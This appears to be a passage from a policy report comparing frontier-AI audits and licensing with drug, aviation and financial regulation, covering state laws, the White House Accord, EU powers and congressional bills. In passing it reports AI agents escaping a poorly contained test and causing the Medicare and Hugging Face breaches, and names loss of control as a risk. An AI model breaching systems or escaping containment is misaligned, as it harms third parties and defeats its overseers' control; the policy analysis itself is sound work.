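Europe has used a similar system for medical devices for decades. A device maker chooses and pays a private "notified body" that the state has authorised to certify products. The German company TÜV Rheinland checked the quality system of PIP, a French maker of breast implants, while PIP was secretly filling implants with cheap industrial silicone. TÜV inspected the paperwork and the factory, usually with notice, and later said that PIP had deceived it. French officials discovered the silicone in 2010, after hundreds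 of thousands of women had received PIP implants. The European Union now requires surprise inspections and supervises notified bodies more closely, but manufacturers still choose them.

### The audits that AI developers face

At the end of 2026 no American law yet required frontier developers to undergo audits, but Illinois had passed one that will. Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state AI laws (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). California passed two weaker laws in September, and AI developers have made voluntary promises.

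| | Who chooses and pays the auditor | What the auditor may see | What follows a bad finding | Position at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | All materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents | The developer publishes a redacted report, and the attorney general may sue | In force from January 2027, with audits from January 2028 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Any firm that wants an audit | Whatever the firm provides, but the report must list gaps in access | The firm gets the report and need not publish it | State criteria due by January 2028 and a register of auditors by January 2029 |
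| White House Accord | The company | No minimum set | A committee of the company's board should see that the company fixes the problem | Companies due to hire auditors by 31 December |
| Embedded evaluators | The developer invites them | The same kind of access as employees, according to the promise | The developer decides what to do | OpenAI agreed to admit four evaluators in November, with less access than it had promised |

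### Illinois and California

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same computing threshold as California's SB 53 and applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It requires a yearly audit by a body with experience in frontier AI safety. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the result. To protect secrets, the developer may require auditors to read documents on its premises and forbid them to copy anything or take notes.

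The auditor decides whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law, which includes following its own safety framework. The law lists the subjects a framework must cover, such as thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but the developer chooses the thresholds. An auditor could therefore report no violation by a developer that had faithfully followed a weak framework. The law firm Akerman compares this to American securities law, under which companies must disclose their risks and investors judge them. That comparison works less well for third-party harm, because people whom a misused model might injure can't avoid the risk by selling shares, as investors can.

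A developer that breaks its own framework or skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even for the smallest firm the law covers, $3 million is 0.6% of a year's revenue. A bad audit does not stop a developer from training or selling a model. State officials receive only a redacted copy of the audit report, whereas a drug firm can't redact the parts of an application that the FDA needs to see.

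The Illinois law addresses only part of the problem that Duflo and her colleagues found. It stops a developer from paying more for a favorable report, but the developer can hire a different auditor the next year. Nobody assigns the auditors or repeats their work. The law passed the state House by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The law also allows a developer to comply by meeting an equivalent federal law, provided the federal law requires independent audits.

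The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes an earlier, bolder version of the bill that would have protected a developer from civil lawsuits over harm from an AI system if a private body chosen by the state had certified the system. Developers would have had a strong reason to seek certification, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier. People injured by a wrongly certified model could have lost their claims.

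The legislature removed that protection. Under the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency will designate expert auditors as "independent verification organizations", but no developer has to use one. In a lawsuit, an audit that meets the state's standards is relevant but does not settle the case. This gives a careful developer a modest reason to pay for an audit that it could show to a jury, but a careless developer can avoid a critical report by not ordering one.

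From 2029, AB 1405 allows only registered auditors to sell audits of whether an AI system's controls comply with California law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not assess systems they helped to build or negotiate for a job with the client during the audit. They also may not assign someone who worked on the same subject for the client in the previous 12 months. Anyone can report misconduct, and the state can remove auditors from the register. These rules are sensible and could matter a great deal if California later made audits compulsory. Akerman notes that the state does not yet have a clear way to check whether developers follow their own frameworks.

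### The White House Accord

Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no one can enforce it in court as a contract with the public.

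Each company promised four layers of checks: internal controls on its models, an internal team to test those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to receive the reports. The accord, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), adds that it may make sense to turn these steps into law as the technology develops. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord creates no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The companies will write the standards together.

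At a meeting with officials on 3 December, each company agreed to hire its outside auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The auditors would thus start work up to a month before the standards were due. The published terms do not require companies to release the auditors' findings.

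The structure resembles financial auditing. The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. The year before, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $25 million from auditing the company and $27 million from other work for it. In 2002 Congress required an independent committee of the board to hire a listed company's auditor, and created a public body that inspects audit firms and can bar them from the work. The accord includes a board committee but no equivalent of the public inspectors. A committee of directors can protect an auditor from managers who dislike a critical report, but its members still answer to shareholders, who would bear the cost of delaying a model but only a small part of the harm it might do to others.

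### Evaluators inside the labs

The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September could learn far more than a yearly auditor. Someone working beside the staff might notice a poorly contained test before the agents escaped, or a warning that managers had set aside. OpenAI's agents caused the Medicare and Hugging Face breaches during internal work, which an audit of published documents would probably have missed.

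The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long stationed its own resident inspectors at every nuclear plant. They report to the commission, not the operator, and the commission normally moves them after seven years at most so that they don't grow too close to the staff. Operators pay for the inspectors through fees but cannot choose or dismiss them. Evaluators at an AI lab, by contrast, are there by invitation. The developer can narrow their access or end the arrangement if they report something embarrassing, and no law requires it to act on their findings.

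Refusing payment doesn't make an evaluator fully independent of developers. METR has not taken money from developers for its evaluations, but it depends on them for access to unreleased models, and that access can come with conditions, as it did in the Hugging Face investigation. An evaluator's main power over a developer is to publish, so its value to the public depends heavily on whether it can publish without the developer's consent.

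Illinois already has part of what it would need to apply the lesson of Gujarat. Its law requires large developers to share the state's costs of running the scheme, and the same fees could pay for auditors assigned by the state. A second team could repeat some of the tests on the same model, which is easier than rechecking a factory's emissions, since those may have changed since the first audit. But Gujarat had hundreds of factories and many auditors, while only a handful of organisations can competently examine a frontier model, and many of their staff have worked for the labs or hope to.

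## Licensing AI models as drugs are licensed

Under most auditing schemes so far, a developer may release a model even if an outside auditor finds it dangerous. A licensing system would let the state block the release, as the FDA can with drugs. Several people have proposed licensing systems of this kind for frontier AI models. The proposals differ mainly in when a developer would need permission, and in whether the developer must prove a model safe or the government must prove it dangerous.

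### Permission before training and before release

*Certified Safe* (2024) contains one of the most detailed plans. It borrows less from the FDA than from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must certify each new type of aircraft. A new federal agency would oversee any model that a developer planned to train with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The developer would need the agency's consent to move from one phase to the next:

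1. **Planning.** The developer discusses the design with the agency and reports how much computing power it will use. Most projects fall below the threshold and leave the process here.
2. **Before training.** The developer applies for authorisation to train, and a board of officials and independent experts examines the application.
3. **Training.** The agency monitors the work and lists the requirements the model must meet. The developer plans experiments to test each one.
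4. **Testing.** The developer runs the experiments and the agency checks the results. If the model passes, the agency sets the conditions of release.
5. **After release.** The developer maintains the safeguards the agency has prescribed.

The application to train must forecast how well the model will perform at several points during training, with a margin of error. Suppose a developer predicts that its half-trained model will score between 50% and 60% on a virology test, and the model scores 75%. The agency could pause the work because the developer evidently did not know what it was building. A developer could try to avoid a pause by forecasting too high, but it would then have to pay for safeguards it didn't need, so it has reason to forecast honestly.

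The application also lists the data centres that will hold the model, and each must be secure enough for the abilities the developer expects the model to have. Rules that start this early would probably have covered the unreleased OpenAI model involved in the Hugging Face attack, but a rule about sales would not have.

Licensing depends on a list of requirements, and nobody yet knows what should be on it. The FAA can require a wing to withstand one and a half times the heaviest load expected in flight. No comparable test would show that a general-purpose model is safe.

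The computing threshold is also a poor long-term measure of danger. *Certified Safe* gives the example of a leading 2021 model with 280 billion weights, which a model with 7 billion outperformed by late 2023. If developers' methods become three times as efficient each year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today will need about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years. The agency would have to keep lowering the threshold, which would give it more models to examine.

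### Anthropic's plan and its draft bill

In June 2026 Amodei also used aviation as his example, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He had previously asked only for laws that made developers disclose their safety procedures, because he thought rules written too early would miss the real dangers. Mythos's hacking ability persuaded him that those dangers had arrived.

Under his plan, qualified third parties would test every model above a computing threshold for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The tester could be a government agency or a private body that the government licenses and inspects. The government could block a release if the tests showed an unacceptable risk. To limit abuse, it could use this power only for the four dangers, and the law would guard against political favouritism.

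The plan would cover only the largest firms. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), it would apply to developers of very large models if they take in more than $500 million a year from AI or have an annual AI research budget of more than $1 billion.

In the same essay, Amodei complains that drugs take seven to eight years to get through regulation, partly because regulators assume that most candidates will fail. He wants AI simulations to replace some of the tests, and does not want drug regulation to become stricter. He may be right that AI will make drugs more predictable while AI models become harder to predict. But these views also suit a company that hopes to sell AI for drug research.

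Anthropic later gave members of Congress a draft bill that would grant the government less power than the essay suggests. As Baker Botts describes it, the government could block a model only if it posed a near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, so automated research alone would not be grounds for blocking a model. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, and no other federal agency could suspend it.

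Under this bill the government would have to prove danger, as the FDA did before 1962. Even then, Frances Kelsey could hold back thalidomide by calling the application incomplete, but a Commerce Department official would not have that option. A court hearing would, however, protect developers from arbitrary orders. Amodei has since endorsed a wider power that would also cover training and internal use.

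In October, Geoffrey Hinton said AI developers should have to convince a regulator that a model is safe before releasing it. Drug regulators weigh safety against benefit. The FDA approves chemotherapy that makes most patients ill, because untreated cancer is worse. Those patients get the benefit and bear most of the risk. With an AI model, the users benefit while strangers may suffer the worst harm, so the regulator would have to decide how much danger to impose on people who never chose it.

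Suppose a model would bring its users benefits worth $20 billion a year but might cause a disaster costing $2 trillion. The expected loss equals the benefits if the yearly chance of disaster is 1 in 100. It falls to $200 million if the chance is 1 in 10,000 and rises to $40 billion if the chance is 1 in 50. A regulator that licensed only models whose benefits exceeded their expected losses would need to know whether the chance was below 1 in 100, and no existing test can establish that.

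### The conditions behind drug approval

Carpenter and Ezell use this kind of uncertainty as one of their main reasons for doubting that an FDA for AI would work yet. They argue that drug approval relies on conditions that developed over decades, and that frontier AI meets only some of them:

| What the regulator needs | Drugs | Frontier AI models |
|---|---|---|
| A product with clear limits | A specific molecule | A model that its developer and customers can keep altering |
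| Firms it can identify | Known sponsors with compliance staff | A few leading developers, but many firms that adapt their models |
| Harms it can measure | Liver damage and other familiar injuries | Some harms that nobody has seen |
| Tests it can observe | Trials that involve hospitals and outside scientists | Mostly private tests inside the firm |
| A way to detect evasion | Doctors, pharmacies and insurers notice unapproved products | Large training runs are visible, but modifications may not be |

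A customer can retrain a model or connect it to new tools, which may make it more dangerous, so it is hard to decide when a model needs a new approval. These changes also limit what a regulator can learn from accidents. The FDA can combine reports from thousands of patients because they all took the same molecule. If every business runs a slightly different version of a model, an accident at one may reveal little about the others.

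Following the economist Frank Knight, Carpenter and Ezell distinguish risks with known odds from dangers with unknown odds. Toxicologists know that many drugs strain the liver, and they know how to measure the damage and how often it occurs. With AI, people can name some possible disasters but not say how likely they are, and there may be others no one has thought of. Before 2008, regulators tested American mortgage firms against imagined crises, but no scenario included a severe enough fall in house prices. Still, Carpenter and Ezell warn against choosing the strictest rule just because someone can imagine the end of the world.

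A model from a country with lax rules could also harm people everywhere, including those who never use it, so common rules among countries would matter far more for AI than for medicines. A drug that fails in trials usually goes unused, but a thief could use a stolen model at once. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether developers should need approval for a large training run or for operating a large data centre. Doctors and pharmacists control much of a drug's use once it is on the market, but no established profession does this for AI.

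A regulator could also have too little information to use its veto well. It might never learn of a developer, see only some of its tests, or approve a model without seeing the modified version that people use. Even if it saw every test, it might miss a dangerous behaviour that none of them brought out. Nobody watches AI developers as closely as regulators watch banks. Carpenter and Ezell note that American government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and that bank regulators collect hundreds of figures from each institution every quarter.

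They leave open the possibility of approval. Frontier training costs so much that only a few firms can do it, and it uses so much computing power that data-centre operators could report it. They suggest starting with lighter measures, such as registration, incident reports and common testing methods, which would teach regulators how to define a model and measure its dangers. The FDA's powers also grew in stages, as pharmacology and statistics improved.

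Carpenter and Ezell also give a reason to doubt that countries will keep weakening their rules to attract business. European drug regulation was once looser than American regulation but moved towards the American standard. They recognise, though, that a gradual approach could fail if an early accident is catastrophic. US drug regulation took 56 years to get from the 1906 law to the 1962 amendments, whereas several generations of AI models can now appear within two years.

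### From "an FDA for AI" to an export ban

Kevin Hassett made his remark on Fox Business about vetting models like drugs, roughly three weeks before President Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI. By then officials had drafted a much weaker order, which kept the review voluntary and ruled out compulsory licensing.

On 21 May Trump postponed signing the order, hours before the ceremony. Görgen, citing the *Washington Post*, writes that Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and David Sacks had each spoken to the president since the previous evening. Trump said the order "could have been a blocker". On 2 June he signed a version with a shorter review.

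Görgen thinks the plan differed from the FDA's system even more in who did the testing than in being voluntary. The draft put the National Security Agency, an intelligence service, in charge of classified evaluations. The FDA must consult the public on its rules, publishes its reviews of drugs and can be taken to court. An intelligence agency keeps its findings secret, and its job is to protect the country, so it might learn what a model can do without telling the model's users. But publishing a full account of how a model helps people break into computers would help attackers, so some secrecy is unavoidable.

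The government forced Claude Fable 5 off the market within weeks of signing an order that ruled out licensing. It used export controls, which restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology, to ban foreign users, even those inside the United States. Anthropic shut off Fable for about 18 days, then restored it with stronger safeguards that hand requests to a weaker model more often.

In this case the government was stricter than the firm, whereas the argument from drug safety relies on firms being stricter than the government. Under self-governance, Fable would have stayed on sale. Outsiders cannot judge whether that would have been a mistake, because the government did not publish its evidence.

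An article for the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, calls the result a licensing system in disguise, and worse than an open one. The writers oppose an FDA for AI because they expect it to favour some firms and punish others. But they note that the FDA must tie its decisions to specific risks, and that a system set up by Congress would have to publish its reasons and let firms appeal. Anthropic had none of these protections. The company said it had tested Fable with officials and received assurances that Fable was safe. The government then acted on verbal evidence from another private company, and Anthropic had to negotiate in private to get the ban lifted.

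The Cato Institute is persuasive about procedure. Its claim that the episode shows what happens to firms that refuse voluntary tests is weaker, because Anthropic says it cooperated. The lesson for developers may be that cooperation doesn't protect them either. The main advantage of informal action is speed, since officials stopped Fable within days of its release. A licensing law could keep that speed by allowing, as drug law does, an emergency suspension followed by a hearing.

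### What the European Union can do

The European Union has a public legal procedure for acting against a dangerous model, although it does not license models. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can:

- demand documents and information from a developer;
- test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, with access that can extend to the source code;
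- require a developer to reduce a serious risk;
- restrict a model's sale in the EU, or have it withdrawn or recalled;
- fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A developer with $50 billion in revenue could face an EU fine of $1.5 billion, 500 times the largest penalty for a single violation under Illinois's audit law. The developer could challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

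The Commission cannot make a developer wait for approval. A developer must notify it within two weeks of learning that a model meets the Act's threshold for the most capable models, normally 10²⁵ computing operations, but may release the model without waiting for a reply. Developers that sign the code of practice also promise to send the Commission a safety report around the time of release. Even with that report, the Commission has to find any problem after the model is in use. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Act mainly covers models that developers sell or supply in the EU, so the Commission has little control over a model that a laboratory in California keeps for its own staff.

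The Commission could have acted against a model like Fable, but it would normally have had to gather evidence first. If the flaw had been as urgent as American officials believed, this might have taken too long.

### The bills in Congress

In September, Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models but would also override state AI laws. By early December there were stronger proposals. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three that would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. None of the three would override stronger state laws. Other members of Congress have proposed different systems:

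| Proposal | Who would test or check | What the government could do | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Independent organisations | Refuse permission to release a model | Introduced in the Senate |
| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the firms | Block a release and limit the pace of development | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan's revision) | Independent organisations | Block a dangerous model, but set no binding safety standards | Revision of a July bill |
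| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu and Moran) | Firms report incidents | Order a slowdown or shutdown | In a House committee |
| National AI Charter Act (Jayapal) | A new federal authority | Refuse a firm's right to operate or the release of a high-risk system | Outline only |

The MONITOR Act comes closest to drug approval, since no covered model could be sold without consent. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect make the Trump administration's current approach official. The bill's sponsor, Adam Schiff, had already written in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that Congress failed on social media by leaving companies to regulate themselves.

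Under the SAFE AI Act, officials could limit how fast a developer's models improve and require a minimum level of human oversight, which would let them forbid fully automated AI research. These powers go further than drug law, which doesn't let the FDA limit how fast a company discovers medicines. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Most of its rules would start 18 months after it became law, longer than many models stay in use, but the government's emergency power to halt a model would start almost immediately.

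Rep. Pramila Jayapal's outline for chartering AI companies borrows from the licensing of national banks. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that firms would have to renew their charters every ten years and could not own both AI systems and the infrastructure that runs them. Licensing the firm avoids the difficulty of defining a model. But a chartered firm could still release a dangerous model, so Jayapal would also require approval of high-risk systems.

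Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack. Firms that defied an emergency shutdown order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers only systems that firms offer to others and doesn't require them to report incidents during structured testing. The attack began in such a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied to the event that prompted it.

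Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, with a 56 to 44 majority in the Senate and at least 259 seats in the House, according to Lau and colleagues. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would need four Republicans to join them. If Trump vetoed a licensing law, overriding him would take 67 votes in the Senate and up to 290 in the House, which would require at least 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) notes that Trump has bristled at anything that might hinder the industry. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes openings for bipartisan bills but calls their scope and timing uncertain.

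### Delay and the cost of a licence

Critics argue that a licence would arrive too late to be useful. If a review took a year, many models would be out of date before approval, and customers would be using older AI that might be less safe. Similar delays have kept good drugs from patients, and an AI licensing agency would have the same reasons as the FDA to lean towards refusal. Delay could also hurt security, since a strict ban on unapproved models would have stopped selected organisations from using Mythos to repair flaws in important software.

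*Certified Safe* answers part of this objection by proposing that officials start work before training and agree on the tests during it, so that only the final experiments would delay release. A licence could also allow limited use first, much as expanded access lets some patients take a drug before approval. Every developer would have to pass the same review, so none would fall behind a domestic rival that skipped the tests.

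A fixed deadline could limit the delay, but it might also let dangerous models through. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal for compulsory government testing. The tester could not block a model, and the developer could release it if the tests were late, so the requirement's effectiveness would depend on the agency's ability to keep up. If the law forbade release until the agency had finished, a shortage of staff would delay every developer. AI developers could pay fees to help fund the staff, as drug firms have done since 1992.

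A second objection is that licensing would protect the largest firms from competition. If an application cost $50 million, it would take 0.1% of a year's revenue from a developer earning $50 billion, but 10% from one earning $500 million. Large firms can also hire former regulators and help write tests that suit their own methods. Amodei's support for licensing does not answer this objection, since Anthropic could afford the process.

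Supporters reply that only large developers would have the heaviest duties. The blog post *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* explains that under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, a developer would need annual independent audits only if it had $50 million in revenue and had spent $1 billion on AI development over three years. A supporter quoted in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, says this would leave smaller innovators free to build. But that freedom would last only until they grew large enough to challenge the leaders. Carpenter and Ezell also think that approval may work best when an industry has few firms, so a regulator might prefer to keep the number small.

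### Politics, foreign rivals and expertise

Officials could use licensing to punish companies they dislike. This danger is greater for AI than for drugs because models produce text and images, so a government could demand answers that favour its views in exchange for approval. A licensing agency would also decide which firms could sell a very valuable product, so everyone involved would have a reason to lobby it.

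Drug approval has suffered from politics too. In 2011 the FDA was ready to allow sales of the emergency contraceptive Plan B without a prescription or an age limit, but the health secretary overruled it. In 2013 a federal judge found the decision political and ordered the agency to lift the restrictions. The judge could compare the decision with the scientists' findings because the law required a record, whereas a judge asked to review the Fable ban would have had much less to examine.

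Critics also fear that an American licence would slow American firms while foreign ones continued. David Sacks told Fox Business that Chinese and other models would have advanced hacking abilities within six months, and he wanted to strengthen American computer systems instead of restricting American companies. But strengthening those systems takes time, which holding back an American model can provide. Licensing could also keep an unapproved foreign model off the American market, but it could not stop a foreign government from using the model or a criminal from downloading it. Firms might move abroad to escape the rules, but a frontier developer would need huge data centres there, and other countries could adopt similar rules, as Europe did with drugs.

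A regulator will usually know less about a new model than the people who built it. The FAA, whose record *Certified Safe* praises, relied too heavily on Boeing in certifying the 737 MAX, letting the company's employees do much of the work. Boeing had added software that could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor's reading, and it later admitted that two of its pilots had misled the FAA about the software. Crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

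An approval regulator can know less than the developer if it can refuse a model whose safety the developer has failed to explain, but it needs enough experts to recognise a bad explanation and enough independence to reject it. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that there are only about five frontier labs, so a government team might assess them faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors. After the 737 MAX crashes, the FAA took the final safety check on each new plane back from Boeing.
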